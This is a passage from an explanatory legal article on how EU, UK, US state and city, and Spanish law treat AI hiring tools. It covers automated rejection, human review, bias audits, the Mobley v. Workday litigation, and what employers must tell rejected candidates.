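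The deletion lasted only until April, when the Presidency put forward a new text on Article 22 at the request of several governments and after looking again at the joint opinion. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), says the new text will preserve both the "prohibition with limited exemptions" and the "rights-based nature" of the provision, which endorses both sides of the old dispute. But the Presidency also restored recital 38, including the statement that automation need not be the only way to take a decision that is necessary for a contract.

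The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, again combines a right not to be subject to automated decisions with the looser reading of "necessary" in recital 38. Recitals do not bind courts, so a judge could in principle keep to the strict reading. But the GDPR doesn't define "necessary", and a judge would find it hard to ignore a recital that does address it. Employers would therefore probably get most of what the Commission had offered them.

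| | Starting point | Does it matter that a recruiter could have decided? | Human review on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law now | Prohibition with three exceptions | Yes, it counts against the contract exception | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Permission in the same three situations only | No | As now |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Right not to be subject to such decisions, with the same exceptions | No, according to recital 38 | As now |
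| UK law since February 2026 | Permission, with limits for sensitive data | Not as a separate condition | Yes, for every significant automated decision |

The governments agreed their final position on 21 October 2026, and it runs to 179 pages, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The wording may have changed since June, so anyone who plans to rely on it should check Article 22 and recital 38 in the final text. The position isn't law, and negotiations between the institutions can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position. Parliament expects to settle that in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites netzpolitik.org. Heads of government had wanted all the pending simplification packages agreed by the end of 2026. Until the institutions agree and the amendments take effect, employers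 in the EU have to comply with the present Article 22, including the strict reading of "necessary".

### Whether to loosen the rule

The Commission gives legal certainty as its reason for the change. Business groups want simpler rules more generally. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, published by the Swedish employers' confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, calls the Council's retreat from simplifying the GDPR a step in entirely the wrong direction.

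A better argument in hiring is that the strict rule encourages employers to disguise automation. An employer that admits to automating decisions has to prove that automation is necessary, while one whose manager clicks through a list of red labels can claim that the rule doesn't apply. Most employers in the ICO's study believed something similar. If the law let employers automate openly, they would have less reason to stage a human review, and candidates might at least learn that they can ask for a real one.

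Opponents doubt that much of the rule would remain. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the proposal as a move away from a general ban. EDRi argues that what counts as "necessary" would depend on how a company designs its own systems. An employer could build its recruitment around a ranking tool, employ two recruiters, and then point out that two recruiters can't read 30,000 applications. Rejected candidates would have to challenge the result afterwards.

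Legal certainty is also a weaker argument than it sounds. In the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note, the Presidency warned that more far-reaching changes to the GDPR could create uncertainty for companies and regulators, and observed that the Commission had produced no impact assessment. Courts would need years to work out what "necessary" still requires once it no longer matters whether a human could make the decision.

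The disagreement is about whether safeguards after a decision can replace a restriction on automating it. In hiring, review on request can't replace that restriction if the people with good grounds for a review rarely ask for one. A looser rule would be easier to defend if it required employers to have people re-examine a random sample of automated rejections and act on the errors they found, since that doesn't depend on anyone complaining. Neither the Commission's version of Article 22 nor the Council's June draft includes this requirement.

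## Checking the laws that apply even when a person decides

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants no longer wants software to reject anyone. Its recruiter now reads all 850 ranked applications, with the score next to each CV, and makes up her own mind. If she really considers each one, Article 22 doesn't restrict her rejections, at least on the narrower reading of the SCHUFA judgment.

The rest of the GDPR and other laws still apply to her use of the score. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an employer needs a data protection impact assessment if it evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. The word "solely" doesn't appear there, so the employer needs the assessment even if the recruiter reads carefully. Outside data protection law, legislators differ on where advice becomes a decision, and some don't distinguish between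 the two.

### The AI Act and a tool's intended purpose

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, classifies systems largely by the use their makers intend. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include recruiting or selecting people, for example by filtering applications or evaluating candidates. A ranking tool therefore belongs on the list even if every employer that buys it treats the scores as advice. The Act calls the company that develops and sells a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". In hiring, these are usually the vendor and the employer.

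General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because their makers didn't design them for recruitment. Their providers should exclude high-risk uses consistently in documentation, marketing and contracts if they want to avoid the heavier duties, according to the European Commission's draft guidance as described in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. If a recruiter pastes 850 CVs into a chatbot whose terms rule out recruitment and asks it to rank them, her employer has changed the system's purpose and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25.

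### Why ranking tools can't use the Article 6(3) exemption

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review;
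- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, which gives predicting someone's performance at work as an example. A tool that scores applicants by predicted suitability does this, so it is high-risk regardless of how much the score influences the decision. Its vendor therefore can't rely on the last condition by arguing that the tool "only makes recommendations", much as SCHUFA claimed its scoring was preparatory.

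Making the classification depend on a score's influence would be worse than applying it regardless, because vendors' duties would then depend on how their clients behave, as SCHUFA's do. The classification can still seem excessive for a crude score that recruiters mostly ignore.

The exemption is still useful for simpler software. It probably covers a program that converts CVs into a common format, finds duplicate applications, or copies employment dates into a table. But a program that uses those dates to label an applicant a "job-hopper" is evaluating her. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database.

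### Who has to arrange human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The Act mentions this risk particularly for systems that give people recommendations, so its drafters evidently didn't think adding a person would be enough.

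Article 26 puts the employer in charge of the people. It must assign oversight to staff who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. (Candidates have rights to notice and explanation as well.)

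The vendor has a problem under Article 14 if its dashboard has no way to advance someone with a low score. If the dashboard allows this but the employer hasn't given the recruiter authority to do it, the employer has a problem under Article 26. Each will probably blame the other, so the contract should state what each provides.

Human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act overlaps with meaningful involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR, but the two differ. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override an output, but not that anyone review every output before it takes effect. An employer could let the tool reject 790 people while a trained employee monitors the results and can step in. That might satisfy the AI Act, but the rejections would still be solely automated under the GDPR. Records of AI Act compliance therefore don't prove that a person considered each candidate.

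### The new date for high-risk systems

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them, and the change was published in the Official Journal on 24 July as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). For Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 will therefore not yet be binding if someone audits a ranking tool in December 2026.

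The amending law didn't remove those duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide that compares the Act before and after the amendment, lists eleven changes, none of them to Articles 6(3), 14 or 26. The law shortens the registration entry for exempt systems but keeps the duties to register and document them. It also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on Article 26, which should help employers.

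How the law treats older systems may matter more than the delay. Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39 of the amending law, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model reached the EU market. A private employer could therefore buy an unchanged 2026 tool in 2029 and remain outside the high-risk rules. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

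It is hard to predict how many hiring tools will benefit from the grace period. Vendors update their software constantly, and replacing the language model behind a CV grader looks like a significant change. Some tools, like the one from pymetrics, use a separate model for each client, and it is unclear whether a model trained for a new client in 2028 would count as the same "type and model". An employer that wants to rely on the grace period should ask the vendor for a dated history of design changes.

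The AI literacy duty in Article 4 already applies to every employer that uses AI. It originally required organisations to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level. A recruiter who reads 850 scores should already have had some training about them, rather than waiting until late 2027.

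### New York City's test of weight

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making when an employer screens candidates for a job or employees for promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of it, and notify candidates. The audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability.

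Under the city's rules, an output "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's judgment. A score that a recruiter considers alongside each full file does not necessarily meet this definition.

So the law covers the recruiter's decision if the score counts most, even if she reads the whole application and is free to disagree, but not if the score counts no more than the applicant's experience. No other rule discussed here works quite this way. It is hard to apply because recruiters don't assign percentages to what they read. The employer is also the first to judge whether its own practice is covered, and it has an interest in concluding that the score doesn't count most. Hiding some scores, the test described earlier, would give it better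 evidence than asking the recruiter.

The penalties run to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit, but a low risk of a fine doesn't change who the law covers.

### California's two answers

California has one set of rules on privacy and another on civil rights, and they treat this recruiter differently.

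The privacy rules, which the state's privacy agency finalised in September 2025, apply to larger businesses. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules on automated decision-making do not apply if a recruiter does all this, but they do apply if the recruiter only glances at the red labels and rejects everyone who has one. Under the rules as adopted, businesses already using such technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

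An earlier draft would probably have covered the careful recruiter too, because it extended to technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that the reviewer uses as a primary factor. The agency dropped that wording during 2025. The resulting test is close to the British test of meaningful human involvement, and an employer that can prove to the ICO that its human review is real should have most of the evidence it needs in California.

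The civil rights rules have applied to employers since 1 October 2025. They define an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes an employment decision or "facilitates human decision making" about one, which covers a tool that produces a score for a recruiter to read alongside the file. The rules confirm that California's existing discrimination law applies to these tools, and they require employers to keep the related records for four years. They don't prohibit the tools or require an audit, but any bias testing is relevant when someone brings a claim, and an employer that did none will have a harder time defending itself.

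### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act never took effect. The legislature had scheduled it for 30 June 2026, but on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Guides to the 2024 law are still easy to find online, but they are now a poor basis for compliance.

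Colorado's new law applies to consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 and focuses on notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. It drops the old duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). The general prohibitions on discrimination still apply.

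Colorado's law applies when the technology "materially influences" a decision. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists predictions and recommendations among the outputs the law covers, and employment among the fields. On an ordinary reading, a score can materially influence a recruiter who also reads the CV. Unlike in New York, the score doesn't have to outweigh everything else. If the recruiter rejects a borderline applicant partly because the tool gave him 0.43, Colorado's law probably covers the decision. An employer would probably find it hard to claim that scores it pays for and shows to recruiters have no influence.

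The phrase resembles the one in Article 6(3) of the AI Act, but in Colorado, whether the law covers a ranking tool depends on the tool's influence. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, the state's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosure requirements by 1 January, the day the law takes effect.

### Discrimination without an automated decision

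Discrimination law applies whether software advises or decides, because an employer can discriminate with or without software. Under the American theory of disparate impact, a claimant must show that a group did significantly worse, identify the practice responsible, and show that it caused the difference. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone intended it. EU and British law on indirect discrimination similarly covers neutral-looking practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage, unless the employer can justify them.

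In the original process, the recruiter read only the top 60. Suppose that 250 of the 850 ranked applicants are over 40, and that six of them (2.4%) reach the top 60, along with 54 of the 600 younger applicants (9%). She then invites one of the six (17%) and 11 of the 54 (20%) to interview. She has treated the two groups in the top 60 almost alike, but overall a younger applicant was still more than four times as likely to get an interview.

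Reading all 850 gives her a chance to correct this, but only if she departs from the scores often enough. If she follows them, the disparity remains and the employer is still responsible for it. The employer also can't count on correcting the disparity later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled that a better overall result after promotions was no defense for a test that disproportionately excluded Black candidates. That case concerned a test people had to pass, so it is most relevant when a low ranking means nobody reads the application.

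### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case on AI hiring tools is against Workday, a vendor that says it does not make hiring decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that used its recruitment platform. He says those employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He applied for one of them at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within an hour.

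Workday replied that the federal laws against employment discrimination don't cover software vendors. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Those laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated part of their traditional role of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday's tools. She saw no basis in the statutes for treating delegation to software differently from delegation to a person.

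At the hearing, Lin had asked about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that applicants could sue the employer for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. Without liability for agents, apparently nobody would be liable. Lin closed this gap by reading "agent" according to its plain meaning. The CJEU had closed a similar one in the SCHUFA case by reading "decision" broadly.

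Lin went further in her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), which let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. Workday argued that it made no recommendations, apparently because its system couldn't reject anyone unless the employer took some part. Lin answered that, under Mobley's theory, the AI participated in the decision-making process, "a concept that is broader than auto-rejections". One Workday feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares a CV with the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant labelled "low" could belong to the group if the employer received that label, whether or not a recruiter then read her whole file.

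Lin excluded people screened only by criteria the employer had chosen. Then, she wrote, Workday would be no different from a spreadsheet. The ICO exempts static rules from its definition of a decision for a similar reason. The exclusion protects the vendor, but an employer whose own spreadsheet filtered out older applicants would still be responsible.

None of this establishes that Workday's tools discriminate, because both orders ruled on allegations, not evidence. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view, but the age claim remains in the case. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June Lin also allowed claims under California law to proceed, along with a claim that the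 software can screen people out through signs of disability such as gaps in employment. Workday calls the allegations false and says that its technology considers only job qualifications.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to split it into individual cases and to refuse nationwide classes for the race, sex, age and disability claims. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge Workday's role only job by job. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

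That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants to any employer are rejected or hear nothing. It would be more useful to know whether older applicants fared worse, relative to younger ones, where the feature was on. The plaintiffs haven't shown that either. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data didn't include it, although Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for it.

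The recruiters' role could still determine the outcome of the case. If Lin accepts the job-by-job argument at the hearing on 9 March 2027, thousands of applicants may have to prove separately that a score affected them, and few could afford to. Human review would then make a discriminatory tool harder to challenge, even though the tool would still be unlawful.

Federal regulators are unlikely to fill that gap. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, supported Mobley earlier in the case. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered it to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The order concerns federal agencies and doesn't abolish private claims. Some states, meanwhile, are tightening their rules. Employers in Connecticut have not been able to use AI as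 a defence to a discrimination claim since 1 October 2026, according to Mills.

An employer can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing its own results for each group. In the EU, a new Article 4a of the AI Act lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The article does not require this testing.

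### The 1,000 applicants under each rule

The table assumes that each law applies to the employer and the job. The last column covers the 60 applications that the recruiter originally read, or all 850 if she reads every one.

| Rule | Applies from | 150 stopped by the permit question | 790 ranked but unread | Recruiter reads the file alongside the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | May 2018 | Disputed | Yes | No, if she has real influence |
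| AI Act high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 | No | Yes | Yes |
| New York City Local Law 144 | July 2023 (enforcement) | No | Yes | Only if the score counts most or overrules other conclusions |
| California privacy rules | 1 January 2027 | Probably | Yes | No, if she meets the test for involvement |
| California civil rights rules | October 2025 | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if the score materially influences her |
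| Discrimination law | Already in force | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The permit question falls outside the AI Act because software that only carries out rules written by people isn't an AI system under the Act. The question can still cause discrimination, for example if the form wrongly rejects people with a valid but unusual immigration status.

New York City regulates the tool, and its ranking alone has already decided the other 790 cases. The employer therefore needs the bias audit even if the recruiter gave the score no weight in the 60 files she opened.

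## Telling candidates how the AI output was used

A rejected applicant usually can't tell whether a recruiter or a ranking tool made the decision. In the example of the 1,000 applicants, the recruiter sent the same email to the 48 people whose applications she had read and the 790 whose applications she had never opened. The two groups have different rights, but they can use them only if the employer tells them how it used their scores.

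### What the GDPR requires, and when

Three articles of the GDPR, in almost identical words, require employers to give candidates information about automated decisions. Article 13(2)(f) applies to data that the employer collects from the candidate, and Article 14(2)(g) to data from elsewhere, such as a networking site. Both require the employer to provide the information without waiting for a request. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the candidate to the same information whenever she asks for it.

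The employer must tell candidates if it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. It must also, "at least in those cases", give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of the automated decision-making for them.

The employer must give Article 13 information when it collects the data, so the notice belongs on the application page, before the candidate presses "submit". Article 14 information is due within a month, or at the first contact with the candidate if that comes sooner. A score arguably falls under Article 14, because the CJEU applies that article to data a controller generates itself. A single notice on the application page can satisfy both articles. The employer has a month to reply to an access request under Article 15, plus two more if the request is complex.

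Lawyers can read "at least in those cases" in two ways. On the narrow reading, only Article 22 decisions require an explanation of the logic, and an employer may volunteer one in other cases. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this view in the Uber case. On the broad reading, Article 22 decisions are the minimum, and fairness may also require an explanation when a person decides after seeing a score. The wording slightly favours the broad reading, since "at least" would be an odd choice if the duty could never go further. But the three articles don't identify the other cases, which makes the broad reading hard to enforce. In WP251, the EU regulators call it good practice to give the same information about profiling outside Article 22, and they require enough information in any event to make the processing fair.

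Even on the narrow reading, an employer can't keep mediated use secret. The GDPR requires all processing to be fair and transparent, and the employer must tell every candidate why it uses her data and who receives them. Recital 60 adds that people should know about profiling and its consequences, and doesn't limit this to automated decisions. The score is also personal data, so a candidate can ask for a copy. What she may not get is an account of how the tool arrived at it. (Failing to tell drivers enough about automated decisions was one of the breaches behind Uber's 2026 fine.)

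### The refused phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025) is the leading judgment on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone operator refused a woman, whom the Court calls CK, a contract costing ten euros a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B).

When CK asked for an explanation, D&B told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that D&B had not explained enough. D&B provided nothing more, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already complied.

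CK challenged that decision in the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert. He considered that she needed at least:

- the data about her that D&B had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value she had received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data produced the same value.

He also wanted D&B to list the scores it had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

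The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result in their case (paragraph 57), because nobody can usefully contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The controller must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data was used (paragraph 61). The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand how the data was used. The controller must explain the process even if it is complex.

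The Court suggested that the controller could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result (paragraph 62). For CK, that might have been a sentence about how a different address or age would have changed hers. Giving the person the formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59).

The word "actually" matters here because the Vienna court saw clear signs that the score D&B had sent CK was not the assessment that led to the refusal. If so, the CJEU said, CK was entitled to see the real assessment, and D&B had to explain why the two differed (paragraphs 64 and 65). An employer could make a similar mistake by sending candidates the vendor's general brochure when its own version of the tool uses different weights.

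### Trade secrets

D&B had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their information if that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that this general exclusion conflicts with the GDPR, which requires the competing interests to be weighed in each case. A controller that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see (paragraph 76).

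The commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* points out that consumers still can't obtain the protected information directly. A candidate who has to wait for a regulator will have missed the job, but this problem affects only the disputed information. Telling one applicant that a missing certificate lowered her score by 0.1 points reveals very little about a vendor's model, so an employer should rarely need to invoke secrecy for that kind of explanation. If the secret belongs to the vendor, the contract should allow the employer to show the details to a regulator.

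The judgment concerns only decisions covered by Article 22(1), but since the SCHUFA case these can include a score that the employer relies on heavily.

### Explaining a ranking

Telling candidates what would have changed their result works well when the cut-off is fixed. For example, an applicant who scored 0.43 can understand that one more year of relevant experience would have raised her score to 0.51, above the cut-off of 0.5.

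When a recruiter reads applications from the top of a ranking, an applicant's result also depends on how others scored. Suppose an applicant scored 0.66 and ranked 104th, and the recruiter stopped after the 60th application, which scored 0.71. The employer should give her both scores and both ranks, because telling her only that she needed a higher score wouldn't help her. It can do this without identifying anyone else.

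If a language model grades the same CV 0.43 on one run and 0.52 on the next, the employer can't honestly say that a missing certificate decided the result. The employer could have the model grade the CV 20 times with the certificate and 20 times without, and compare the averages. But it would still have to admit that the original result depended partly on chance, and few employers will want to put that in writing.

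Some explanations are accurate but give the candidate nothing to act on. A person assessed through games may learn that she would have passed if she had taken more risks. She can't change that, but she can at least ask what taking risks in a game has to do with the job.

When several changes could each have raised a candidate's score, an employer can choose a convenient one as its explanation. It should give the changes with the largest effect. For general notices, Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* suggests rating each input as of high, medium or low importance, and saying whether the algorithm is advisory or decisive. It also says that a company that can't describe what an AI system measures should admit this and compare similar inputs that led to different outputs. These recommendations were written for gig-economy platforms, but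 they suit hiring well.

### The AI Act's duties when a person decides

Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, an employer that uses a high-risk AI system to make decisions about people, or to "assist in making" them, must tell those people that it is using the system on them. The duty is the same for direct and human-reviewed use. Recital 93 adds that the employer should describe the system's purpose and the type of decisions involved, and tell people about their right to an explanation.

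Article 86 gives a candidate the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies if the employer took the decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the candidate considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it matters most under mediated use, where the GDPR's right to an explanation is doubtful.

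CK could ask how D&B's system had produced her result. It is less clear that an applicant whose file a recruiter read could ask how the tool calculated her score, but under Article 86 she could ask what part the score played and why the recruiter turned her down.

It is also unclear how much the score must have influenced the recruiter for Article 86 to apply. Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output, but Article 86 doesn't contain that word. An employer might therefore refuse to explain a decision in which the score counted for little. To justify the refusal, however, it would have to describe the score's role, which is much of what the applicant wanted to know.

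Article 26(11) applies to recruitment tools from 2 December 2027, like the other high-risk duties. Article 86 probably does not apply yet either, because it depends on the postponed rules for classifying systems as high-risk, though a candidate might argue that it does because it is in a separate chapter. An older tool that qualifies for the grace period may be exempt from both provisions even after 2 December 2027.

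| What the candidate can learn in the EU | Direct use | Mediated use |
|---|---|---|
| That the employer scores applicants, and why | Yes | Yes |
| Her own score, on request | Yes | Yes |
| How the tool arrived at the score | Yes | Disputed |
| What part the score played in the decision | Yes, under the GDPR | On request under Article 86, probably from December 2027 |
| How to have a person review the result | Yes, if the employer relies on contract or consent | No equivalent right |

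### Spain's decree on workplace algorithms

Spain has gone further for employees with Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October 2026. According to *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms* (Rijo, 2026), companies must tell each worker in writing that they use algorithmic or automated decision-making systems. If a system contributes to decisions on matters such as pay, hours, tasks, promotion or dismissal, the company must also explain the system's criteria and operating rules, and can't just refer to the law or a collective agreement.

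New employees must receive this information before the job starts. Existing employees can ask for it, and the company has 30 working days to answer. The rules generally apply to jobs lasting more than four weeks.

The government strengthened the text after its March draft. That draft, the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's *Real Decreto por el que se transpone la Directiva (UE) 2019/1152* (2026), required companies to explain how they calculate variable pay and the criteria for receiving it, especially where algorithms play a part, but its general clause on algorithms covered only the existence of such systems and the working conditions they affected. By September, the government was promising workers access to the algorithmic criteria and rules that determine working conditions in general, according to the Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's *El Gobierno aprueba blindar el derecho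 a la información de las condiciones* (2026).

The decree doesn't appear to cover rejected applicants. It adds detail to companies' duty to inform their workers, and the draft applied only to people covered by Spain's Workers' Statute. Of the 1,000 applicants in the example, only those hired would learn anything, and they would learn how software affects their pay or shifts, not how it ranked them.

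Since 2021, Spanish companies have had to inform works councils of the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that may affect access to employment, including profiling, according to Spain's official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2021). Employment law doesn't give the same right to the candidates these tools rank. They have to rely on the GDPR, which the Spanish data protection agency has been applying to such tools. Rijo reports that the agency told one company to carry out risk checks and arrange real human review before switching on a candidate-screening system.

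### Two notices for the same tool

Suppose an employer uses a tool that scores CVs and written answers from 0 to 1. If the system automatically rejects everyone below 0.5, the notice could read:

> We use software to score applications for this job from 0 to 1. It compares your work history, qualifications and written answers with the requirements in the advertisement. Work history affects the score most, and qualifications least. If you score below 0.5, our system will reject your application automatically, before anyone reads it. Last year this happened to about four in ten applicants. If it happens to you, you can ask us to explain your score, send us anything you want us to consider, and challenge the result. A recruiter who can reverse the rejection will then review your application. We keep two interview places free for this until 12 June.

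If a recruiter reads every application, the first paragraph stays the same and the rest changes:

> A recruiter will read your application with the score next to it and decide whether to invite you to interview. She can invite people with low scores and turn down people with high ones. You can ask us for your score and for the reasons for our decision.

Both employers still need to provide the usual privacy information, such as the legal basis and how long they keep the data. The first employer also needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2), because telling people about an unlawful rejection doesn't make it lawful. In its notice, the second employer promises to give reasons, which current law may not require. It can do this with little extra work if its recruiters write a short reason for each decision.

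### Statements that mislead

Neither notice fits the original example, in which the recruiter read 60 of the 850 ranked applications and then stopped. Employers in that position often describe their process in a way that is true only for the applications someone opened.

| Statement | Why it misleads | More accurate version |
|---|---|---|
| "A recruiter makes all decisions." | She never opened 790 of the 850 ranked applications. | "A recruiter reads the highest-ranked applications. Last time she read 60 of 850. If she doesn't reach yours, the ranking decides the result." |
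| "AI only supports our recruiters." | This is true of 60 people. | "The score decides which applications a recruiter reads." |
| "We have no minimum score." | In practice the ranking stopped people at rank 61. | "We have no fixed minimum, but we don't usually read every application." |
| "We may use automated tools." | The employer knows that it does. | "We score every application that passes the work-permit question." |
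| "After careful consideration, we will not be taking your application further." | Nobody considered it. | "We filled our interview places before reading your application." |

The last statement is probably the most common, because it comes with the default template in the applicant database. It also causes the most harm, because a candidate who believes that someone considered her case has no reason to ask for a review.

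A candidate won't know which rights she has if the employer covers every possibility with one sentence, such as "decisions may be automated or made by our staff", even though that sentence is true.

### Answering a rejected candidate's access request

An access request is about one person, so the employer can't answer it by pasting in the privacy notice. The ICO makes the same distinction for the British safeguards, asking for information about the actual outcome and the factors behind it. Under direct use, the answer might be:

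> Dear Ms Novak, you asked how we decided on your application for team leader. Our software scored it 0.43, below our cut-off of 0.5, so our system rejected it automatically on 4 May without anyone reading it. The software used your work history, your qualifications and your answers to our four questions. Your score was low mainly because the software found no experience of managing staff. It did not count your four years as a head nurse. If it had, your score would have been about 0.58, and a recruiter would have read your application. If you think this is wrong or want to add anything, please reply by 10 June, and a recruiter who can reverse the rejection will review your application. We enclose a copy of your data, including the score, with details of why we use them, who has received them and how long we keep them. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

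Ms Novak can spot the mistake because she knows that head nurses usually manage staff. If the employer had written that its software "considers a range of factors, including experience", she would not have been able to spot it.

If a recruiter had read the application, the answer should say so and give her reason: "A recruiter read your application on 6 May and could see your score. She turned it down because the job is mostly managing staff, and she found no sign that you have done this." Ms Novak could dispute that too, though she would have no right under Article 22 to have someone look again.

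A candidate who suspects that nobody read her application can ask when someone opened it. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the CJEU held that people have a right to know when and why staff consulted their data, but usually not who did. The employer's log should show whether anyone opened her file before the rejection.

### Whether lighter duties reward a nominal reviewer

An employer that lets software reject people needs a legal exception, has to explain the logic of the score and must offer a human review. If a recruiter makes the decision, the employer can avoid all three requirements. One objection is that this rewards employers for adding a reviewer who does nothing. In the example, a recruiter would need 39.5 hours to read the 790 applications but only about two hours to click through them at ten seconds each. The employer could then claim that Article 22 doesn't apply,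 and the candidates would know less than if it had admitted to automating the decisions.

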